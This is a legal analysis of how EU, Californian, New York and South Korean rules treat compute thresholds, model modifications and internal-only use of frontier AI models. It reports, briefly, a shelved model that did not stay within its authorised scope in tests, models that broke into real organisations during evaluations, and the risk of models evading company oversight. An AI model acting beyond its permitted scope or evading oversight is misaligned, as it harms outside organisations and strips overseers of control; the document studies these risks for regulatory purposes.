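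The wider reading seems better, because it makes little sense to bring a company under the law on the first day of training and then ignore what its model does for the next seven weeks. Still, a company facing a penalty would rely on the words "was trained".

Because of the same gap, if the company sold access to the intermediate version on 10 February, it could argue that it had not deployed a frontier model and owed no transparency report. That argument would not work for any version it sold after 19 February.

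A company's intentions can also change during a training run, and nobody outside the company would see the change. A company that starts out aiming for 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, but it becomes one when it decides to carry on past 10^26. A company that plans to exceed 10^26 but stops at 6 × 10^25 presumably ceases to be one, since it has not reached the threshold and no longer "intends" to.

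SB 53 does not explain when a developer has "initiated the training" either. Companies usually test their methods on small runs first, and it would be a stretch to treat the first of those as the start of the model. The European Commission counts from the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may follow. The EU also avoids California's problem with half-trained models, at least for notification, because its rule expressly covers a threshold the model has yet to meet.

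### No minimum period of availability

Neither California's definition of deploying a model nor the EU's definition of placing one on the market requires the model to stay available for any length of time. If a developer opens its API to customers at 9 a.m., discovers a serious fault and closes it at noon, it has still deployed the model under California law, and its transparency report was due by 9 a.m. If any of those customers was in the EU, the developer has also placed the model on the Union market.

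If the developer relaunches the same model a month later, the European date does not change, because only the first supply counts. In California, the relaunch may not require a second report, since the duty applies to new or substantially modified models.

A minimum period would spare companies that open access by mistake, but it would be easy to abuse. If a model counted as deployed only after 30 days, a company could withdraw it on day 29 and start again. A minimum period would make even less sense for weights that anyone can download, since people who copied the file in the first hour can keep using it for years.

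SB 53 comes closest to setting a test of quantity. It requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The statute does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours of use, the share of the company's work or the importance of the tasks. Ten engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security software may matter more than a thousand employees who use it to edit emails.

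Because the review is part of a decision, it should come before the extensive use begins. That works if managers decide on 9 March to give the model to every engineer the next day. In many companies, though, use is more likely to grow gradually, from three engineers to a whole department, without anyone deciding to expand it. A developer could solve this by setting a number in its framework, such as 50 regular users, above which the review is required. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so that number would bind them.

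### The EU's single lifecycle

Developers keep changing their models after launch. They fine-tune them on new data, compress them to run on cheaper machines, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation). The European Commission decided that drawing lines between all these versions would be too hard. Under its guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes work others do on the provider's behalf.

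Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with the earlier draft, describes the provider's own later work, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, as "never a new model". It also notes that the compute test for new models applies only to downstream actors.

So when the developer in the example fine-tunes its model in July, it does not place a new model on the Union market, and no dates reset. It must still update its technical documentation and account for the change in its assessment of systemic risk, which is supposed to be continuous.

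This helps regulators, because a provider can't shed its duties by renaming an old model. But a large improvement after release may not trigger a new notification if the model was already above the threshold. The Commission would then have to learn of the change from the updated documents or from its regular contact with the company.

Models from before August 2025 also get two extra years to comply that, according to the Commission, apply throughout the model's entire lifecycle. If a provider launched a model in July 2025 and released a much better fine-tuned version in March 2026, that version would still have until August 2027 to comply. A rival that launched an equally capable model in March 2026 from a new pre-training run would have had to comply from the day of launch. Some providers therefore had a legal reason, as well as a financial one, to keep improving an old model instead of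 training a new one.

The line between further development of a model and a new model is not always sharp. A provider could begin a second enormous training run from the weights of its old model. This could be called "subsequent development" of the old model, and so part of the same lifecycle, or a new foundational run, since it uses a large amount of data to build general abilities. The Commission instructs providers to count the operations that went into any existing weights they build on, but this affects only the compute total, not whether there are now two models. Calling it a new foundational run seems more natural when the second run is larger than the original, and calling it subsequent development seems more natural when it is a small fraction of the original. In between, the provider would be wise to ask the AI Office.

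### The one-third rule for other companies

A downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes somebody else's model, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

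The Commission chose a fraction because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. If the original model has N weights and its developer trained it on an amount of data D, the compute is about k × N × D, where k is a constant. A company that continues training the same model on new data D′ uses about k × N × D′. When one divides the second figure by the first, k and N cancel and D′/D remains. For ordinary training, then, the one-third rule asks whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. (The shortcut is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model uses much of the compute to produce its own attempts.)

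Few companies come close to meeting this test. If the original developer used 15 trillion words and a hospital group fine-tunes the model on 10 billion words of medical notes, the hospital group has used less than 0.1% as much data. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and says the test is mainly meant for the future, when companies may use more compute to change models.

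A modifier needs to know the original figure to apply the rule, and developers often keep it secret. If the modifier does not know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a model with systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for any other general-purpose model

For the largest models, the substitute limit is far lower than a third of the actual training compute. A third of a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations is 2 × 10^26, sixty times the substitute limit. A modifier that uses 10^25 operations is far below the limit if the original developer discloses the total, but well above the substitute limit if the developer refuses. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the total, but the developer has no matching reason to provide it.

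It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, so the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the German customer in the example fine-tunes the model this way, the result might count as the developer's own work and so remain part of the same lifecycle. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, newer answers from the AI Office indicate that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

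For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to be one too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for that class, such as testing the model, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents.

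The one-third rule can miss dangerous changes that use little compute. A short round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to stop refusing harmful requests may increase the risk far more than a long one that teaches it Portuguese. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the fraction is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, describing modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Companies that make small changes will probably rely on the FAQ. The guidelines also don't specify whether to add up the compute used in a series of changes. If a company makes four modifications, each with a tenth of the original compute, the total exceeds one third but no single modification does.

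### "Substantially modified" in California

California requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified" and instead requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

The July fine-tuning could therefore require a report from one company and not from another. One company might count any version that gains a new type of output, such as video. Another might count only versions that do markedly better in its tests for dangerous abilities, and a third might set a compute threshold. All three approaches seem to fit the statute. Because a large developer must follow its framework, outsiders can at least compare what the company promised with what it did. The developer can change its criteria, but if the change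 is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Frontier developers with annual revenues of $500 million or less do not need a framework. They must still publish a report for a substantially modified version of a model, but they do not have to disclose how they decide whether a version is substantially modified.

California's approach can catch a small change with large effects, which the EU's fraction tends to miss. But it also makes the number of reports depend partly on each company's definition. A developer that announces four versions in a year might publish four transparency reports in California but have notified the Commission only once.

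### Two modified models

The two regimes can produce opposite results even when they measure the same operations. Suppose a translation company and a drug-research company each modify another developer's model and sell the result in both Madrid and Los Angeles.

| | Translation company | Drug-research company |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Modification | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
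| Modification as a share of the original | 37% | 10.5% |
| Total | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Above one third (EU)? | Yes | No |
| Above 10^26 (California)? | No | Yes |

The translation company becomes a provider in the EU. The original model was already above 10^25 operations, so the new version is presumed to carry systemic risk and the company has to notify the Commission. It has no duties in California, because the total compute is less than half of the state's threshold. The European result could change if the compute estimate is off. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and if the original model really took 3.9 × 10^25 operations, a third of that would be 1.3 × 10^25 and the company's compute would be below the threshold for becoming a provider. The company also would not have become a provider if the original developer had done the same work, because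 that work would have been part of the first model's lifecycle.

If the drug-research company knows or can estimate the original model's compute, it does not become a provider in the EU, because its modification used far less than a third of that amount. If it can do neither, the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 applies, and the company becomes a provider because its modification used three times that much.

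In California the model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which brings it to 1.05 × 10^26 operations, so the modified version looks like a frontier model. It is hard to say who its frontier developer is, because the definition of that term refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The original developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and the drug-research company used only 10^25 itself. If the definition is read literally, neither company used enough, and nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report an incident for the model.

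Another reading avoids this problem. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the compute from the original run. On this reading, the whole total counts toward the drug-research company, which becomes a frontier developer when it starts the modification. This fits the law's purpose better, but it would surprise a company that used less than a tenth of the compute, especially if the original developer never told it how close the model already was to 10^26 operations.

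If the original developer had made the change itself, it would have used all 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and California would require a transparency report when it deployed the new version. The developer could not avoid the report by calling the modification minor, because the earlier version was below the threshold and the new one would be its first frontier model.

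## Models used only inside the developer

OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for about six months before the company released it in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which cites the model's system card. No reporting law applied to GPT-4 at the time. A law that applied only once people outside the company had access would not cover such a period, when a company's most capable model might already be writing its code or searching its files.

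Developers can also use AI internally for work that matters more than drafting emails. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The public could already use Gemini, so only the agent was internal. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached that goal. A developer with a system like that has a reason to keep its best model internal, at least for a while.

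A developer may also keep a model internal because testing reveals a problem. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. GPT-6.1 Astra is unreleased in the ordinary sense, but a reporting law may still cover it. The rules for such a model are fairly clear in California but still open to dispute in the EU.

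### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers internal use separately from deployment. According to AGORA's copy of the text, a large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing.

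A developer must summarise "any assessment", so one that carried out none in a given quarter might have nothing to send. It could not avoid assessments altogether, because it must explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, and it must follow that framework. But if the framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could be nearly empty.

The summaries can also arrive too late to serve their purpose. Suppose the developer in the running example sends them at the end of each quarter. Its engineers start using the new model on 10 March, and the company finishes its assessment in mid-April. The office receives the summary on 30 June, two months after the first customers got access. If the event of 20 March qualifies as a critical safety incident, the office would hear about it by 6 April, 15 days after the engineer discovered it. The incident form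 would also show that the incident was associated with internal use.

Very few people will read the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from the public records law. The office's annual public report covers incidents but leaves out the summaries, even in combined form. SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

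The main requirement that doesn't apply to these models is the transparency report, because staff use isn't deployment. A Californian company could therefore use a frontier model for years without publishing the model's name, its purpose or the fact that it exists. The framework describes the company's methods and doesn't have to list its models. The developer may also redact trade secrets from the framework. If it does, it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets.

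Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework and don't have to send summaries. A start-up with one very large model and few sales could therefore use that model internally without telling the state anything until a critical safety incident occurred.

New York's transparency report has the same gap because the final Act no longer counts a developer's own use as deployment. The state's incident report still includes an item on internal use, and a large developer must still have a disclosure statement on file for a model it uses only internally.

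### Four readings of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no provision on internal use as direct as California's. Pistillo wrote his memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people who test them, and it appeared in December 2025. He calls the question open and finds four phrases in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, that could cover internal use:

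| Phrase in Article 2(1) | Internal use it might cover |
|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service AI systems" | A company gives its staff in Paris a tool that it built for itself |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | The same tool, if the staff use it for the company's business |
| "Deployers of AI systems" in the Union | The Paris office's use of the tool, wherever the company built it |
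| "Output produced by the AI system" that people use in the Union | Staff in California run the tool and send the results to Paris |

All of these phrases concern systems, but a large developer's heaviest duties, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for systems depend on how people use them, while those for models apply whatever the use. A coding assistant could fall within the Act as a system and still be subject to few duties. Each reading therefore needs a second step to bring in the model duties.

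The reading based on "putting into service" is the most convincing. Article 3(11) defines the term as supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", and it's hard to see what "own use" means if it excludes a company that builds a tool for its own staff. Pistillo adds that the definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether insiders or outsiders use it. This reading has two weaknesses. Nobody has settled what "in the Union" requires, so it's unclear whether the definition covers a tool that runs on servers in Ireland for engineers in California. The Act also determines a system's intended purpose from written material, such as instructions for use and technical documentation, and engineers who build a tool for themselves may not have written any.

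The case for "placing on the market" is weaker. Pistillo cites the Blue Guide, which explains commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, in which "in the course of a commercial activity" includes use in the trader's own business. He argues from these that a company could place a system on the market by making it available to its own staff for business purposes. Few people would say that an office tool had been placed on the market. Pistillo shares this doubt and concedes that his reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The reading also fits the wording poorly, since Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" while the definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market".

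The reading based on deployers is sound but limited. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, as a developer's Paris office does. But deployers' duties differ from those of providers, so the reading would not by itself require anyone to assess the model's risks. The reading may also depend on Article 3(11), because the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, treat "use" as covering any moment after a system has gone on the market or into service. On that interpretation, somebody must first have put the developer's system into service.

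The phrase about output in Article 2(1)(c) could cover some internal use. Pistillo's example is a company outside the Union that uses an internal system to automate its AI research and shares the results with staff in the Union, who then use them. The example fits the wording, since the preamble counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. But this reading may be too broad, because the whole system would fall under the Act if one engineer in California used an internal tool to write ten lines of code and a colleague in Munich ran them. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, though the article doesn't offer one.

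### From systems to models

A developer could argue that a model kept in-house is outside the Act. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. On this reading, legislators left models out of "putting into service". Article 3(63) supports the argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

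Pistillo is not persuaded, mainly because of recital 97. Engineers usually use a model inside a coding tool that can open files and run programs, and that tool is a system. Under the recital, the model therefore counts as on the market once the company puts the tool into service for its staff, and the model duties apply from that day. He also points out that the alternative would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

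This is a good answer, but it relies heavily on a recital. Recitals help interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. Pistillo himself uses that principle to set aside a sentence in recital 109 that would widen the exemption for research. A developer could use it against him by arguing that Article 3 defines placing on the market as supply on the Union market, and that giving a tool to its own engineers doesn't supply it to a market. Pistillo could reply that recital 97 only explains a vague definition. His argument is probably stronger, since the European Commission repeats the recital's rule in its guidelines, but the guidelines don't bind a court.

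Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The model duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines list, as one way of placing a model on the market, using it for internal processes that *are* essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support his broad reading of "placing on the market", but he quotes only the words "internal processes" and leaves out the two conditions. Those conditions partly undermine his reading, because they would be pointless if every business use counted.

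The guidelines do not define "essential". Read literally, the word describes the process, so it doesn't matter how much the model contributes to it. Writing software is essential at a company that sells software, so if the engineers use the model for even a tenth of that work, the company would have placed the model on the market. A developer would prefer to ask whether it could provide the service without the model, which is a reasonable test but not the one in the guidelines.

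The exception may not cover the largest models. The European Commission's questions and answers, citing recital 97, add a further condition that the model must not carry systemic risk. Those answers are older than the guidelines of July 2025, which don't repeat the condition in their example but don't withdraw it either. If the condition still reflects the Commission's view, it decides most of the cases that regulators care about. A frontier model, as California defines it, has used more than ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its developer could not rely on the exception without first persuading the Commission that the model posed no such risk.

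### The research exclusions

Developers could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts a system or model that somebody built "specifically" for scientific research and development and put into service with that as its "sole" purpose. The words "specifically" and "sole" make this exclusion difficult to claim for a model that a company uses to do AI research. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if someone uses it for research.

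The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research covers product development, including trials in a pilot plant or in full production. Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions: the scale of the work and its purpose.

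By those tests, a "model organism", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault in isolation, is probably scientific. A model built so that researchers can trace its internal calculations probably is too. An internal model that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not count as scientific, because its results feed straight into products.

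The comparison with chemicals has limits. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, and Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, where about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing the Higgs boson. Purpose is just as hard to judge, since a general finding about how models learn may become next year's training method. A developer would also cite the EU's data protection regulation before the rules for chemicals, because the regulation's preamble defines scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded research.

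Even on the wider view, Article 2(6) does little to exempt a general model that staff use across the company, because the developer did not build it only for research. The objection is therefore weak for a frontier model, though it is strong for a model made for one study. Pistillo leaves open an intermediate case, in which a company puts a general model into a system that it built purely for scientific work. Since the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", the company could argue that only one of the two has to be built solely for research.

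Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This covers work on a model, such as training it or checking it for faults. Once staff use the model for their jobs, the exclusion applies only if that use doesn't count as putting a system into service. If Pistillo is right about "own use", the exclusion ends on the first day of such use, but otherwise a developer could use the model for years under the heading of development. The article is therefore a strong defence for genuine testing, but it adds little to the argument over internal use.

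According to the European Commission, some duties apply even while a provider is still developing a model it intends to sell. They include notifying the Commission about the largest models, documenting training and testing, and assessing systemic risks that may stem from development itself. This makes the dispute over "own use" much less important for these models. If a model like GPT-4 stayed inside its developer for six months today and then went on sale in Europe, the provider would have to assess systemic risk during those six months under either reading of "own use". The choice of reading matters most for models that a developer never means to sell, and for those, like GPT-6.1 Astra, that it decides to hold back.

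Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, after Pistillo wrote. The research exclusions remain in the consolidated text of 27 July, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

### A coding model, a customer service model and GPT-6.1 Astra

Suppose a large Californian developer has a frontier model that only its engineers use, to write code. California requires the framework, the summaries and any incident reports, but never a transparency report. If all the engineers are in California and their code stays there, the AI Act does not obviously apply. If 40 of them work in Munich, the company has put the coding tool into service for its own use in the Union, and recital 97 extends the Act to the model. The exception for internal processes does not apply if the Commission still excludes models with systemic risk from it, and it may not apply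 anyway because writing software is essential to what the company sells. In that case, the company would have a provider's duties for a model that no customer has used. It could avoid those duties by ending the Munich office's access, although that would not make the model safer.

If a developer uses its model for customer service, whether that is internal use in California depends on the arrangement. If customers type questions into a chat window and the model answers, the developer has made the model available to third parties for use and must publish a transparency report. If the model drafts replies that employees read and send, the use looks internal, because customers receive the model's text without having access to the model. Many companies would start with employees reviewing drafts and move towards automatic replies as employees stopped checking them. A customer who emails a question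 and gets an automatic reply is arguably using the model, even if nobody has told her it exists.

The European Commission lists the chat window as an example of placing a model on the market, at least once the company opens it to customers in the Union. The drafting arrangement probably counts as well, because answering customers may be essential to the service, and the model's use could affect people's rights if it helps decide who gets a refund or whose account to close. On this point the EU rule is stricter than California's, which does not depend on how an internal model affects outsiders.

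GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case, partly because little public information about it is available. If only OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators had access, OpenAI has not deployed it in California and owes no transparency report. OpenAI's other duties continue despite its decision to shelve the model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so OpenAI's framework applies for as long as it keeps the model. If OpenAI trains the base model further and sells the result under another name, that will be either a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. OpenAI would normally owe a transparency report for it, but the report would not have to mention that the model began as GPT-6.1 Astra.

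Under the EU's guidelines, a provider's later work on a model belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The name GPT-6.1 Astra suggests it could be a further development of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. If it is, and if GPT-6 Astra is on the Union market, OpenAI would have to include the shelved version in its risk assessment and documentation for that model, even though the version has no users. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a new pre-training run, it counts as a separate model, and OpenAI should have notified the Commission of it if its plan to sell the model, which it dropped in September, included Europe. OpenAI's remaining duties would then depend on what it does with the model. Training the base further is development, which Article 2(8) exempts. If staff in OpenAI's European offices used the model for their daily work, the question of "own use" would arise again.

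### Arguments for and against covering internal use

Release is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. A developer's staff may use a model before its safeguards are finished, and may give it access to things few customers could reach, such as the company's code, its training machines or the weights of other models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies AI research as one of the most consequential internal uses of models. The fear is that models will help build stronger models faster than people can understand or control the results. A rule that applies only from release also gives companies a reason to keep such models internal.

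Supporters of wider coverage can also cite Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This shows that a model can harm outsiders without being released to them. It is weaker evidence for regulating internal *use*, because the company was testing the models. Even if Pistillo is right about every phrase in Article 2(1), Article 2(8) would still exclude tests done before a model goes into service. California's incident rule has no such exclusion, since it applies to frontier models that are in use, being tested or being sold. The case for reporting incidents at every stage is therefore stronger than the case for treating staff use as a kind of release.

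Companies object mainly that reporting could expose trade secrets. A note to a regulator can reveal that a company has a model its rivals don't know about, and roughly what it can do. California keeps the summaries confidential, which lowers the risk of a leak but also prevents anyone outside the office from checking them. Some of the information becomes less sensitive with time. On the day it releases a model, a developer could publish how long its staff had already been using it, since rivals would gain little from knowing by then. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed this period for GPT-4, which was six months.

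Documenting every internal version would also hinder research. A laboratory may produce hundreds of versions of a model and try most of them for only an afternoon. If each trial needed its own documentation, researchers would run fewer trials, including fewer tests for dangerous behaviour. This is a good argument against applying the EU's full documentation duties to every internal version. It is a weaker argument against California's rule, which applies only to large developers and requires summaries of assessments.

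The hardest problem is deciding when an experiment becomes use. On 10 March, an engineer in the running example gives the new model a real fault in the company's software to see whether it can fix it. The repair works and she keeps it, so within ten minutes she has both tested the model and used it. The purpose of her request doesn't settle which of the two it counts as, and Pistillo doesn't say exactly which activities Article 2(8) exempts before a model goes into service.

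Permissions might work better than purpose as a test, because companies usually keep records of them. Lawmakers could say that internal use begins when a model can change the company's working software without a person approving each change, or when employees outside the team that built it get access. An inspector could check either date in the logs. The first test would miss a model that only gives advice, even if managers no longer question that advice. The second would cover that model, but it would also cover one that a safety team had borrowed for a day of tests.

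## The compute and capability thresholds in each jurisdiction

Who uses a model, and from what date, is relevant only if the model is large or capable enough for a law to cover it. The main compute thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, a thousandfold difference.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Can the developer contest it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and output of language, or of images or video from text (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Yes, because the legal test is generality | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
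| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with notification, risk assessment, incident reports and security duties | Yes, with evidence about capabilities | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incident reports | No procedure | The legislature |
| California, large developers | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, summaries of risks from internal use | No procedure | The legislature |
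| New York, RAISE Act | The same two thresholds as California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | No procedure | The legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same as California and New York | Similar duties, plus audits from 2028 | Probably not | The legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and potential for widespread harm | Risk management, incident response, documents for the ministry | It can argue that one condition is missing | The government, by amending the decree |
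| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | No procedure | The Secretary of Commerce |

A delegated act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under a power the AI Act gives it. The American order no longer applies, but several later laws use its main threshold.

### The origin of 10^25 and 10^26

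Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The limit was lower for models trained on data such as DNA sequences, presumably because officials worried that a fairly small model could help somebody design a pathogen. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so the order targeted the next generation of models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

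The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also dates from 2023, but it covered a model that was already in use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The White House set its threshold several times higher than that estimate.

The South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributed its choice of 10^26 to trends abroad, particularly the American standard, and to advances in the technology. It also noted that the EU used 10^25 and California 10^26. The US federal order had been revoked ten months earlier, so the American standard that Korea followed was in practice California's.

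The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations reflect how large the leading models were, or soon would be, when lawmakers chose them. None of these explanations identifies an ability that models gain at either threshold.

### How the Commission arrived at 10^23

The EU's lowest threshold was derived in more detail. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters (roughly the same as weights) and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The European Commission wanted one number combining the two. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

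To check whether that was realistic, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, fell just under the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22. Another with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, was just over it at 1.3 × 10^23. A strict billion-parameter test would have reversed both results, so the preamble's wording and the Commission's shortcut for applying it can classify real models differently.

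The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower, 10^22, in its consultation draft of April 2025 (copy available from Open Future, 2025), which started from the same definition in the Act. A billion-parameter model would have exceeded that threshold after training on fewer than 2 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the figure after discounting the pure research models in its comparison. That is a fair reason in a law about commercial supply, but it means the threshold depends a good deal on which models the Commission picked for comparison.

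To meet this criterion, a model must pass the compute threshold and also produce language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations therefore doesn't meet it. The Commission gives language special weight because a model that produces it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. A program that only transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 operations, meets both parts of the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission still wouldn't count it as general-purpose because it does just one job. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose with less than 10^23 operations. The criterion is therefore a starting point, and a company with an unusual model still has to look at what the model can do.

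### Revenue and the heavier duties

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's 2025 bill originally treated a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the change to a revenue test narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations.

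Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on training a frontier model and earned $60 million last year. It would have been a large developer under the 2025 bill's spending test, but it isn't one now, so the heavier duties don't apply to it. If a subsidiary of a retail group with $20 billion in sales trains one frontier model for $80 million, the subsidiary is a large developer today because the group's revenue counts. It would not have been one under the spending test.

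The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 1 January 2028, however many people use its models before then.

Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, since most companies of that size have audited accounts. Compute spending is hard to define when a company owns its chips or gets cloud credits from an investor instead of paying the list price. Revenue also roughly indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research has no sales revenue from it, so a revenue test works worst for internal models, which are also the hardest for regulators to see.

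New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as the Empire AI consortium, which provides computing for research in the state. California has no such exemption. Few universities could pay for 10^26 operations at today's prices, so the difference will matter more as compute gets cheaper.

South Korea also looks at revenue, but for a different purpose. The International Trade Administration reports that a foreign AI company without an office there may need to appoint a domestic representative in any of these cases:

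- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million)
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million)
- it had an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year

The representative gives the ministry somebody to contact. Whether the safety duties apply is a separate matter, and company size does not decide it.

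### South Korea's additional conditions

Korea's safety duties apply only to systems that meet all three conditions described in Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A system must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, represent state-of-the-art technology, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* describes the draft decree slightly differently, as a compute threshold plus criteria that the ministry would publish in a notice. If the final decree works that way, the ministry can change those criteria without changing the compute threshold.

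The developer must then run a risk management programme throughout the system's life, update its risk assessments every quarter and set up a team to deal with incidents. It must send the ministry its documentation within three months of determining that the system meets the conditions. Eichen puts the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is trivial for a company that can train such a system, so the ministry's power to order corrections is likely to matter more.

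Developers can dispute whether a system meets the second condition. A system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations may be state of the art when it appears and well behind its rivals two years later, and it's unclear whether the duties then end. It's also unclear how far behind the leaders a new system must be to be exempt from the start.

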